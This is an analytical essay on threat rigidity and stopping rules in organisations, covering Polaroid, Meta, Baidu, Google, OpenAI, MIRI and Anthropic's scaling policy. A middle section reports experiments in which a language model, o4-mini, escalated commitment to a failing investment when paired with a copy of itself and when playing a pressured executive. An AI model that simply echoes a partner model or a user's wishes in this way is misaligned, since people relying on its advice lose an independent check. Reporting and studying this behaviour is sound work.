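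Better evidence comes from a 1997 study by Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput, who followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. After senior managers left, the banks set aside more money for bad loans and wrote more of them off. Turnover among outside directors had no such effect. This would make sense if the managers who had approved the loans were reluctant to admit that borrowers wouldn't repay them. But new managers also have a selfish reason to write off loans early, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors and the next year's results will look better by comparison. The extra write-offs may therefore reflect a bias in the other direction rather than less bias.

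Giving up a loan is also a smaller change than giving up a premise. Gary DiCamillo came to Polaroid from the toolmaker Black & Decker in 1995. He hadn't spent his career on instant film and could have blamed its problems on other people. Under him the company brought out digital cameras, but its plan in 2001 still depended on selling consumables at high margins, as the inertia account would predict.

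Replacing the managers is a drastic way to get a company to consider what some of its staff already know. Nystrom and Starbuck also advised top managers to listen to dissent from below. Burgelman and Grove gave similar advice, but added that someone must eventually end the debate so that the company can act. Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, suggest borrowing practices from organisations that handle danger well, such as crew resource management, which trains airline crews to use everyone's information and to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. Their paper synthesises earlier work and concerns emergencies. It may take years to learn whether an engineer's doubts about the company's premise were right, compared with minutes for a copilot's warning.

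Separate units, like those at some of the newspapers Gilbert studied, also bring in people who don't hold the old premise, but the parent company's leaders must still decide when to give it up.

### Rules for stopping

With a stopping rule, an organisation makes part of that decision in advance. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) compared several ways of reducing escalation of commitment. Participants chose a product to support, learned that it was doing badly, and then decided how much more marketing money to give it. Three of the methods reduced their commitment. One was to set a minimum target and agree to change course if the product missed it. Another was to make failure less threatening to the participants. The third was to tell them that others would judge them by how they made the decision, whatever the result.

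These methods suggest different causes. Making failure less threatening should help if people escalate to protect themselves, as Staw argued in 1976. Setting a minimum target should help if people are mainly unsure what counts as failure, as Bowen thought. The experiment supports both explanations, and they are compatible. Judging people by their process could also plausibly help in companies, because a manager who can show that she followed a sensible procedure has less to fear from reporting that the product failed.

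William Boulding, Ruskin Morgan and Richard Staelin (1997) studied the same problem with experienced managers. The managers launched an imaginary product and then received results that should have led them to withdraw it, but many wanted to continue. Giving them better information when they decided whether to continue did little to stop them, because they ignored it or interpreted it in the product's favour. Setting a stopping rule before the launch reduced commitment to the product, and so did having someone new decide whether to continue.

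This result counts against responding to every failure by asking for better reports, because the person reading the report already wants to keep the product. A rule chosen beforehand avoids this problem, because the person choosing it does not yet know which answer it will give. But the managers in the experiment were deciding about one product over a short time. A company's premise affects many products, and a single result is rarely clear evidence for or against it.

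A rule for a premise therefore has to combine several weak signs. Suppose a company checks three indicators every quarter and reviews its premise if at least two of them miss their targets. Each indicator misses with probability 0.2 if the premise is true and 0.7 if it is false, and the misses are independent. If the premise is true, the chance of an alarm in any quarter is:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

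The first term covers the three ways exactly two indicators can miss, and the second covers all three missing. So the rule gives a false alarm 10.4% of the time. With 0.7 in place of 0.2 and 0.3 in place of 0.8, the same formula gives 0.784, so the rule catches a false premise 78.4% of the time.

The table compares this rule with a looser and a stricter one. The last column assumes that the managers were 80% sure of the premise before the quarter began.

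| Review if | Alarm when the premise is true | Alarm when the premise is false | Chance that the premise is true after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one indicator misses | 48.8% | 97.3% | 67% |
| At least two miss | 10.4% | 78.4% | 35% |
| All three miss | 0.8% | 34.3% | 9% |

In any one quarter, a company using the strict rule will miss a false premise about two times in three. If the quarters are also independent, the company will take nearly nine months on average to detect a false premise under the strict rule, and about four months under the two-miss rule. But a false alarm will interrupt a good strategy only about once in 31 years under the strict rule, compared with once in two and a half years under the two-miss rule.

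Which rule is best depends on what an alarm costs. Suppose a needless review costs $5 million, and each quarter spent on a false premise without a review costs $10 million. For managers who are 80% sure of the premise, the expected cost per quarter is about $0.85 million with the two-miss rule, $1.35 million with the strict rule and $2 million with the loose one. The strict rule becomes cheaper than the two-miss rule only when a needless review costs more than about $11.5 million. Few reviews cost that much, but closing a factory by mistake easily could. A company should therefore be quick to review a premise and slower to abandon it, since the premise still has a 35% chance of being true after the two-miss rule gives an alarm.

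In practice the misses won't be independent. A recession can make all three indicators miss at once, even if the premise is sound. Suppose one quarter in ten is a recession, in which each indicator misses with probability 0.7 although the premise is true, and that misses are rare enough in other quarters to keep the overall miss rate at 0.2. The two-miss rule's false alarm rate rises only from 10.4% to 12.9%, but the strict rule's rises from 0.8% to 3.7%, more than four times as high. A manager who treats three misses in one quarter as near proof that the premise is false may be seeing the effects of a recession.

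The choice of indicator also matters. A rule based on camera sales would have alerted Polaroid too late. A better indicator would have been the share of their pictures that digital camera owners printed, with a target agreed in advance.

A rule also does nothing if the people it binds can change it when it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Sometimes an organisation has learned something that makes the old rule a bad one, and outsiders can't easily tell this from a loss of nerve. One remedy is to require that any change be approved by people who don't run the strategy, such as a committee of outside directors. These directors need their own sources of information, since Penn Central's board relied on what the managers told it.

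### Asking an AI adviser

A language model might give useful advice on whether to abandon a strategy, since it has no career to protect and didn't choose the strategy. But it learned from human writing and may reproduce human habits. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from April 2025, with versions of Staw's investment experiment.

When the model played the executive, with $20 million to divide between the two divisions, it did the opposite of Staw's students. It gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if it had inherited the choice. Staw's students, in the same position, gave about $13 million to a failing division they had chosen. The model gave over $14 million to divisions that had done well, whoever had chosen them.

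Barkett and colleagues go a little too far in calling this rational, because a division's past results don't determine where research money will do the most good, and a weak division may need it more. The more interesting finding is that having made the earlier choice had little effect on the model's decision, which shows no sign of self-justification. However, the test reused Staw's case, including his two divisions and the dates 1967 to 1972, and textbooks have described that experiment for decades. The model may have recognised it as a well-known warning against putting more money into a failing investment and answered accordingly.

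In a second test the model advised a vice-president who had made the first decision. When the division was failing and the vice-president wanted to put more money into it, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials. An adviser should oppose such a plan, but the other results are strange. According to the paper, when the first choice had gone well, the model supported a plan to stay with it in 5.6% of trials and a plan to leave it in 85.8%. If the paper interprets these figures correctly, the model usually failed to recognise when persistence was justified.

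The model did worse when paired with a copy of itself. Barkett and colleagues had two copies discuss a failing investment over three rounds of messages. The pair escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy made the final decision and the other only advised, and in 99.2% (249 of 251) when they decided as equals. This looks like the pressure to agree that Janis described in groups, although two copies of a model may agree simply because they are nearly identical.

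The 99.2% figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. The paper reports that one division received an average of 46% of the money in the first arrangement and 99% in the second, but 49% overall. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the overall average should be about midway between their averages. At least one of the figures is therefore wrong.

In the last test, Barkett and colleagues told the model that it was a vice-president who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, he was getting divorced and he had a child's university fees to pay. On average, the model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. The test had no comparison group without these pressures, so it can't show which of them mattered or how much the model would have given otherwise. The model may also have played the character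 well rather than made an error of its own, since a man whose stock options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it.

These percentages may not apply to the much stronger models released since o4-mini. The experiments still suggest that executives should give an AI adviser the evidence without saying who chose the strategy or what they hope to hear, and that they shouldn't treat agreement between copies of one model as a second opinion. They could also fix a stopping rule beforehand and ask the adviser to apply it, which would make it harder for them to explain away a missed target.

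An adviser also depends on the information people give it. At Nokia, an adviser would have had only the same optimistic reports on Symbian as the top managers, unless someone had given it the engineers' test results.

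## AI companies under competitive pressure

Searches of the research literature found no study that applies threat rigidity to companies developing AI. The nearest work concerns people whose job is to raise problems. *Organization Matters* (2025) is a qualitative study of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It describes how an organisation may resist when testers find a serious flaw, because fixing it would mean changing the product substantially. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) proposes that competitive pressure can weaken ethical oversight even when a company keeps its oversight structures. In both, people who raise problems fail to change a decision, but neither paper tests whether managers who feel threatened use less information or share control with fewer people.

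Nobody seems to have published interviews about Meta, Baidu, Google and OpenAI comparable to those on Penn Central and Nokia. Applying threat rigidity theory to them therefore means interpreting public documents, mostly speeches, leaked memos, earnings calls and press reports. These show what the companies decided but seldom what information their leaders used.

Executives also choose their public words to suit an audience. In February 2025 Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, told investors that a change of strategy reflected "deep confidence in our technology leadership". Both a confident executive and a frightened one would say this, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate of which he was. Reorganisations are better evidence because they are costly, but technology companies reorganise often, and an organisation chart doesn't show whom the chief executive listens to.

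Still, public decisions can show whether companies that centralise under threat always keep their premise, and give some idea of whether narrowing helps when the premise is sound.

### Meta closes a model

Meta and Baidu both changed their minds about whether to publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but customers can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Companies often call open-weight models "open source", although the Open Source Initiative said in 2023 that Meta's Llama 2 didn't qualify because Meta restricted how people could use it.

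In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for openness in a public letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Meta's Llama models with Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. He didn't want Meta to depend on another company's AI as it already depended on Apple's phones. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so Meta could give its models away without losing revenue. The premise was roughly that Meta would gain more from other people building on Llama than it would lose by giving competitors the technology. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* quotes his intention to stay open "generation after generation".

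Zuckerberg also predicted that the next year's models would be among the best in the industry. This was the first of his predictions to fail. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. But Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower. Meta then delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the family.

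Llama 4's poor reception was weak evidence against the premise, since a company can also train a disappointing closed model. The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up that published a strong model in January 2025, supported Zuckerberg's claim that open models would catch up. But it made his strategy less attractive for Meta. If developers preferred to build on a Chinese model, Meta would benefit less from Llama than it had expected. And if other companies were going to publish good models anyway, Meta could avoid depending on a closed one without paying to train its own.

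In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division recruited heavily from OpenAI and other competitors. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs there, and Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". His remark clearly describes constriction of control, but he presented the change as a way to work faster, which managers can want even when they don't feel threatened.

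According to threat rigidity theory, competitive pressure should have strengthened Meta's habit of publishing its best models. But the New York Times reported in July 2025 that the leaders of Meta's new AI division were discussing a move to closed models. In April 2026, Meta kept Muse Spark closed, the first model developed under Alexandr Wang, according to Axios (*Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*). Meta therefore concentrated control and departed from its established practice within a year.

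The two are compatible because centralisation makes an organisation follow whatever its few decision makers believe. The old premise is harder to challenge while they hold it, but people below them can do little to stop a change once they change their minds. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so the company's strategy always depended on what he believed. He also brought in people who had worked at closed developers. Like the new managers in the earlier cases, they were outsiders, and they had no past decision about Llama to defend.

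Threat rigidity can explain both an open Muse Spark and a closed one if Meta's well-learned response is identified only afterwards. A defender of the theory could argue that this response was always to buy or copy rivals, not to publish models. Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp when they were growing quickly, and it copied Snapchat's disappearing stories. Buying into Scale AI and adopting Meta's rivals' practice would then be what the company had always done under threat. This describes Meta fairly, but to test the theory, a researcher would have to name the well-learned response before seeing what the company does.

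It is also unclear how much of the premise Zuckerberg gave up. In April 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing its models if their abilities changed so much that publishing them would be irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". So he may have been applying his 2024 condition when Meta closed Muse Spark, although it was vague enough to cover almost any decision.

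In August 2026 Meta released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg urged the US government to lower the barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*. He seems to have kept the belief that open models are useful to Meta, but he dropped, at least for a while, the belief that Meta should publish every generation of its best model.

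### Baidu opens one

Baidu, the Chinese search company, moved in the opposite direction. In an internal speech on 11 April 2024, its CEO, Robin Li, dismissed open models as small and poorly tested, as *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024) reported the next day. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* quotes his reasons at length, and they form a fairly detailed premise.

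He expected closed models to stay ahead permanently. Outside programmers can improve Linux because they can read its code, but they can't contribute much to a model, because nobody can tell from its weights why they have the values they do. He also thought a closed model would be cheaper to run than an open one of equal ability. Developers make the best small models by distillation (training them on a larger model's output), and the best large models were closed. Finally, he argued that a company needs the revenue from a closed model to pay for computing power and talented staff.

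Li said that Baidu's staff had argued intensely about openness when its Ernie model came out in March 2023. They had decided that other companies would publish open models anyway, so one more would make little difference. Caixin (2024) reported that Zhou Hongyi, who runs the security company 360, publicly called claims that open models are inferior "nonsense". Li kept to his view, describing open models as an "intellectual tax" in July 2024 (Zhang, 2025) and as inefficient in September (Sun, 2024).

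DeepSeek's R1 was strong evidence against Li's claims about ability and cost. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on difficult reasoning problems at a much lower price, and anyone could download it. It was weaker evidence about revenue, because a hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek's work. R1 showed that an open developer can obtain computing power and talent without selling much, but not that publishing a model is profitable.

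Li changed his position within weeks. By mid-February 2025, Baidu had decided to publish the weights of its upcoming Ernie 4.5 model and make its chatbot free. On the *BIDU Q4 2024 Earnings Call* on 18 February, Li said the company had learned from DeepSeek that "open sourcing the best models can greatly help adoption". He explained that people try an open model out of curiosity and some keep using it.

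The self-justification theory fits this case badly, since Li had defended the premise most publicly and then reversed it himself. However, he had already argued that open and closed models are equally useless without applications (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*). He repeated the point on the call, so he could change his policy on openness and still sound consistent.

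Poor financial results may have contributed to Li's change of mind about closed models. Advertising brought in 65% of the revenue of Baidu's core business, and advertising revenue had fallen 7% from the year before. But it had been weak throughout 2024, while Li was still defending closed models, so it doesn't explain the timing as well as DeepSeek does. Baidu's model, Ernie, had also gone without a major upgrade since October 2023. Its popularity could have suffered because it was old rather than because it was closed, and an executive determined to defend closed models could have said so.

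Baidu put DeepSeek's R1 into its search engine, according to Fortune (2025), and offered DeepSeek's models to its cloud customers, so its staff could see how people used a competitor's product. It did not behave as if it were shutting out unwelcome information. Baidu also had a commercial reason to offer the models, because it earns money when customers run anyone's model on its computers. Executives said on the call that customers who started with models tended to spend more on its other cloud services. Cloud revenue had grown by 26% in a year, so giving away a model to attract such customers could make sense even if the model itself never earned anything.

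The change was partial. Baidu planned to start publishing Ernie 4.5 on 30 June 2025, in what Realnoe Vremya's *Крупнейшая разработка Китая в области ИИ со времен DeepSeek* described as a staged release. But the more powerful Ernie 5.0, which VentureBeat covered that November, was proprietary, and The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* reported that its successor was closed too. Li had said that the lesson of DeepSeek was to open the best models. Within a year Baidu was opening its older and smaller models and charging for its best. It had given up the belief that openness makes no difference, but apparently still believed that its best model should earn money.

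### Baidu's centralisation

Baidu concentrated control mainly after the reversal. Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the company created two model departments under Li's direct control, one for general-purpose models and one for business applications. In May 2026 Baidu added a committee to oversee everything from research plans to commercial use, which CnTechPost's *Baidu steps up AI offensive with new model committee* (2026) described as further centralisation.

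Baidu's November reorganisation followed a quarter in which it lost 11.2 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion), mostly from writing down assets, according to TrendForce. Falling results, tighter control and a closed flagship model look like threat rigidity, but the new structure can't have caused the decision to keep Ernie 5.0 closed unless Li had already been running things that way informally. Baidu unveiled the model on 13 November, twelve days before it announced the new departments.

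The decisions of one company, Baidu, are therefore too little evidence to establish whether centralisation helps or hinders the revision of a strategic premise. There was no sign of a recent reorganisation when Li reversed his position in February 2025, and the company later moved partway back as control tightened.

CnTechPost noted that Alibaba had also set up a group technology committee in April 2026. Alibaba had published open models for years, and they had won more recognition among developers than Baidu's Ernie. If both companies centralised within a few weeks of each other, a shared need may explain the change better than threat does. Training a large model ties up thousands of chips for months, and when several teams want the same chips, someone has to decide which team gets them.

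Baidu's layoffs fit the theory only in part. Threat rigidity predicts cost cutting, and Caixin's *Tech Brief (Dec. 1)* (2025) called the layoffs the largest in recent years. But the theory also predicts that a company will protect what it knows best. TechNode (2025) instead expected the worst cuts in Baidu's mobile business, which includes search, while the company tried to keep its AI and cloud staff.

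Baidu did fall back on a familiar routine in one respect. According to KrASIA, it built AI into its existing search service while its competitors built new channels to reach users. The newspapers Gilbert studied did something similar when they put their articles online. But search already had hundreds of millions of users, so it was an obvious place to start. By early 2025 about 22% of Baidu's result pages contained AI-generated material, and the company hadn't yet tried to sell advertising on it at scale. Polaroid's executives, who relied on film for profits, would probably have objected to a product without a similar source of revenue.

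### Google's "code red"

In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red", an internal alarm that moves people and attention to one urgent problem. Google had called itself an "AI-first" company since the mid-2010s, on the premise that AI would improve search and its other products, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. ChatGPT's success therefore confirmed Google's view that AI mattered, but counted against its belief that it could safely wait.

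Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, told staff that month that a large company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose from a chatbot's errors. In 2025, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, gave a similar explanation for Google's delay. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him as saying that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line", but that the chatbot still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google.

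Pichai responded by reassigning staff. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reported that several departments had to help develop and release new AI products. Press reports named the new work more often than the projects it displaced. In January 2023 Google cut 12,000 jobs and most of Area 120, its incubator for experimental products, though it blamed the cuts on hiring too many people in better times. In April it merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis.

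Google cut costs, concentrated control and put more people on a technology its researchers knew well, which is close to what Staw and his colleagues predicted. It also gave up its caution about releasing unfinished products, and made the kinds of mistakes it had feared. In February 2023 it announced a chatbot, Bard, whose promotional material contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. The following year, its image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures, and its search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks.

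Google had been right that its errors would embarrass it, but it seems to have overestimated how much lasting harm they would do. By October 2025 its Gemini chatbot had 650 million monthly users, and in November Gemini 3 did very well on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI reported 800 million users for ChatGPT, but those were weekly users, so ChatGPT's lead was larger than the difference between the two figures.

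The code red may not explain Google's recovery, which came almost three years later. Google also had its own AI chips, excellent researchers and an enormous income from search. Silberzahn (2023), in *The incumbent's (difficult) response to a disruption*, argued a few weeks after the alarm that a quick response from an established firm is normal. Such firms nearly always notice a disruption, but it is harder to tell whether they can keep their position. In the theory in *Disruptive Timing*, an established firm may be unable to respond at first but later adopt the new technology and coexist with the newcomer. Google could have followed that course without much alarm.

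### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a code red at OpenAI, telling staff, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT." OpenAI's premise was roughly that having the best general-purpose assistant would attract enough customers and investors to pay for the next model. Gemini 3 was evidence that OpenAI might lose its lead, but Google's gains after a good release, if anything, supported the premise.

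Altman postponed advertising in ChatGPT, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse because he wanted staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025) described teams moving across the company to work on these improvements. The previous December, by contrast, OpenAI had announced new products every day in a campaign it called "12 days of Shipmas" (Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025).

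OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the code red would force the company to focus (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to*). But OpenAI was also expanding its business with large companies, so it didn't narrow its focus completely. The code red didn't clearly restrict information either. The Wall Street Journal reported that the people responsible for improving ChatGPT would hold a daily call, and they may well have learned more from one another than before, even if they thought less about everything else.

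OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This is poor evidence that the code red worked, because Altman had already promised in his memo that a new reasoning model would come out the following week, and claimed that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. The model must have been nearly finished when he declared the code red. Schmitter, a critic, argued that OpenAI was now putting speed ahead of users' safety. This is a reasonable worry about any rushed release, but the release date can't show which tests, if any, the company skipped.

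The postponements were short. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT, and by 5 February it had launched Frontier, a platform for building agents in large companies. On the same day Fortune published *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. Two months of concentrated effort had not stopped rivals from narrowing ChatGPT's lead, though its market share might have fallen faster without the code red.

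TBPN Digest's *OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times* (2025) reported that this alarm was not the first. Altman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that December that he expected to declare one once or twice a year. If a company uses an alarm that often, it has probably become an ordinary way to set priorities, and the dramatic name is weak evidence that anyone was panicking. (OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026 followed safety incidents rather than a competitor's success.)

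OpenAI's response is a plausible example of useful narrowing. Google had made a better version of something OpenAI already knew how to build, so OpenAI's experience still applied. Staw and his colleagues would have called this incremental change and expected the familiar response to work fairly well. Altman also narrowed the company's attention for only a few weeks, and OpenAI resumed the postponed work soon afterwards.

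Narrowing may still have drawn attention away from a weaker premise, that the business could pay for itself. According to Goldman, OpenAI expected nearly $10 billion of revenue from ChatGPT in 2025. That is about $12 for each of its 800 million weekly users, or $1 a month, because most of them paid nothing. OpenAI was also counting on raising another $100 billion. Advertising was one of the few ways to earn money from people who would never subscribe, and it was among the projects Altman put off. A company can quickly see that it has lost its place on a benchmark, but evidence about what users will eventually pay for arrives slowly. The two-month delay probably did little harm here, but a company that continually declared such alarms might never examine whether its business could pay for itself.

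### Copying competitors

Baidu opened a model after DeepSeek's success, and Meta closed one after OpenAI, Google and others had outperformed Llama. Each company reversed its policy and moved towards the competitors that had just embarrassed it. Imitation predicts the direction of both changes, which threat rigidity doesn't. George and colleagues expected decision makers who feel they are losing control to copy respected organisations. But a company can also copy a competitor without feeling threatened, because the competitor's success is evidence about what works.

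Google, OpenAI, Meta and Baidu all later came to offer both open-weight and closed models. Google publishes its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025 while keeping its best ones closed. This makes ordinary commercial sense, because a company can charge most for its best model and give others away to attract developers without losing much revenue.

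This explanation suits Baidu better than Meta. Baidu sells cloud services, so it can earn money from both open and closed models. It closed its best model again after only a few months, but if it had simply been copying DeepSeek, it should have stayed open for as long as DeepSeek kept succeeding. Meta had no comparable cloud business when Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models wasn't how it made money. By closing Muse Spark, Meta gave up some of the benefits he had expected from openness, and without such sales it had less to gain in return. He may have wanted to keep expensive research from competitors, or he may have begun to consider selling access, which would change his premise more than closing one model.

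## AI safety strategies tested by events

Meta and Baidu could judge their premises partly by how many people used their models. An organisation trying to prevent a disaster has no such figures. If no disaster has happened yet, its strategy may be working, the danger may still lie ahead, or there may never have been much danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Anthropic and OpenAI have still changed course on AI safety and publicly explained some of their reasons. Some of these explanations are franker than most company statements, though the organisations also had donors, staff or investors to think about.

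### MIRI gives up a research programme

MIRI, a small non-profit that works on alignment (the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend), had already reversed its strategy once. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on the danger from such AI instead.

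In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme alongside its older theoretical work, as it announced in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director, explained the reasoning in *2018 Update*. Developers train modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. Soares thought that systems built this way would be too opaque to align, and that nobody yet understood ideas such as "optimisation" well enough to say precisely what alignment required. MIRI therefore planned to look for new foundations for AI, designed from the start so that people could see how a system worked, and to hire engineers to test its researchers' intuitions in software.

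MIRI was badly placed to notice if this programme was failing. It kept most of its results secret by default, partly because they might help others build more powerful AI. Soares acknowledged that this would reduce feedback from outside scientists and make the work harder for donors to judge. He also wrote that progress had to be judged mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Bowen's experiments suggest that people can easily keep investing in such a project because no result clearly counts as failure. Soares reported that none of the researchers expected the work to die soon.

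Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the researchers had carried out the plan badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved to different experiments.

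Soares still had some hope for the theory and did not claim to have refuted it. A large part of the problem was that he expected AGI to arrive before such slow work could be finished. Someone who believes this may be right to abandon a theory that is probably true. Suppose a research programme has a 60% chance of being sound but needs 20 years, and there is a 20% chance that AGI will take that long. If the two are independent, the programme has only a 12% chance of helping, and researchers should work instead on any idea with a better chance. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

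### What made the admission possible

Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein came up with the ideas behind the programme. By Staw's theory of self-justification, Soares and Yudkowsky should have been among the last to give it up, but they made and announced the decision to do so.

Money probably made the admission easier for MIRI. It had received about $6.4 million in 2020, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million, and felt secure enough to postpone a formal fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors. Unlike Penn Central, it had no customers or lenders to frighten. But more than two-thirds of the $6.4 million came from a single foundation, Open Philanthropy. If that foundation had cared mainly about this programme, the admission could have cost MIRI a lot of money. The explanation may instead be that MIRI's donors thought better of it for being candid.

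MIRI's secrecy may also have helped, although it had made the failure harder to see. Hardly anyone outside MIRI could build a career or a product on results they had never read, so few had a reason to defend them. MIRI also had its older research to fall back on.

Bourgon gives a cultural explanation, saying that MIRI tries not to build its identity around any particular strategy and should drop one that turns out to be wrong. Many organisations say something similar, but MIRI has dropped strategies for this reason several times.

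MIRI then made a larger change. Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive in autumn 2023, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. By April, MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described them as the organisation's top priority. MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. This change abandoned a premise in the strict sense. In 2018 Soares had insisted that outreach was not MIRI's job, because plenty of other people were doing it and MIRI was better at research.

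According to Bourgon, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of his colleagues had expected, which suggested that less time remained for research. He also said that politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum he attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but that everything else was even less likely to.

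One staff member disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that research would remain MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. MIRI's case fits the forgotten condition in Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's theory, because its leaders felt threatened but didn't expect to win. A defender of threat rigidity could add that outreach was a familiar response for MIRI, which from about 2006 to 2012 had mainly built communities of people interested in such risks. But the audience in 2024 was different and included politicians and the general public.

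### What MIRI still believed

MIRI still believed that smarter-than-human AI built by anything like today's methods would probably be catastrophic, and it still had a low opinion of other people's attempts at alignment. According to the 2020 announcement, the failure of its own programme had not made its leaders less pessimistic about the alternatives, and their next research was unlikely to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

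The failure of MIRI's research programme is some evidence for its view that alignment is hard, since research on a hard problem is more likely to fail. But it is also evidence that MIRI's way of thinking about the problem was mistaken. Soares allowed for flaws in the theory behind the programme, but MIRI doesn't seem to have become less sure of its judgement of rival approaches. If its own failures and everyone else's both confirm that alignment is nearly hopeless, it is hard to see what research result short of complete success could count against that belief. Lakatos would have wanted MIRI to make a risky prediction, such as something current systems will do wrong by a certain date if MIRI is right about them.

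One commenter on Bourgon's announcement predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics but succeed in discouraging people from doing technical research. MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 reported just over two years of reserves, so it could again do without a formal fundraiser. The following year, in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone asked why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other organisations. An employee, speaking personally, defended several of MIRI's past choices, including a research push in 2020 and 2021, which the employee called "absolutely the right bet" although it produced essentially nothing. The employee could be right, because good bets often lose, but a donor would need to know what MIRI had expected from the work at the start to judge the claim.

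### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thought it could make AI safer by building it. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. If a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. The policy called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If models improved faster than the safeguards, the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

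This was a stopping rule, and Anthropic chose it well before anyone knew when it would apply. In the experiments with managers, such rules worked best when chosen that early. Anthropic dropped the rule in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped the original policy would lead staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy the policy. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the test results would help persuade governments and competitors to act, and that governments would be ready to help with the most difficult safeguards by the time those were due.

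The hope about staff had largely come true. Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic adopting its own, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require AI companies to publish safety frameworks.

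The tests were much less conclusive than Anthropic had expected. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and newer models are available by the time such studies finish. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The strictest safeguards looked unattainable for a single company, and RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

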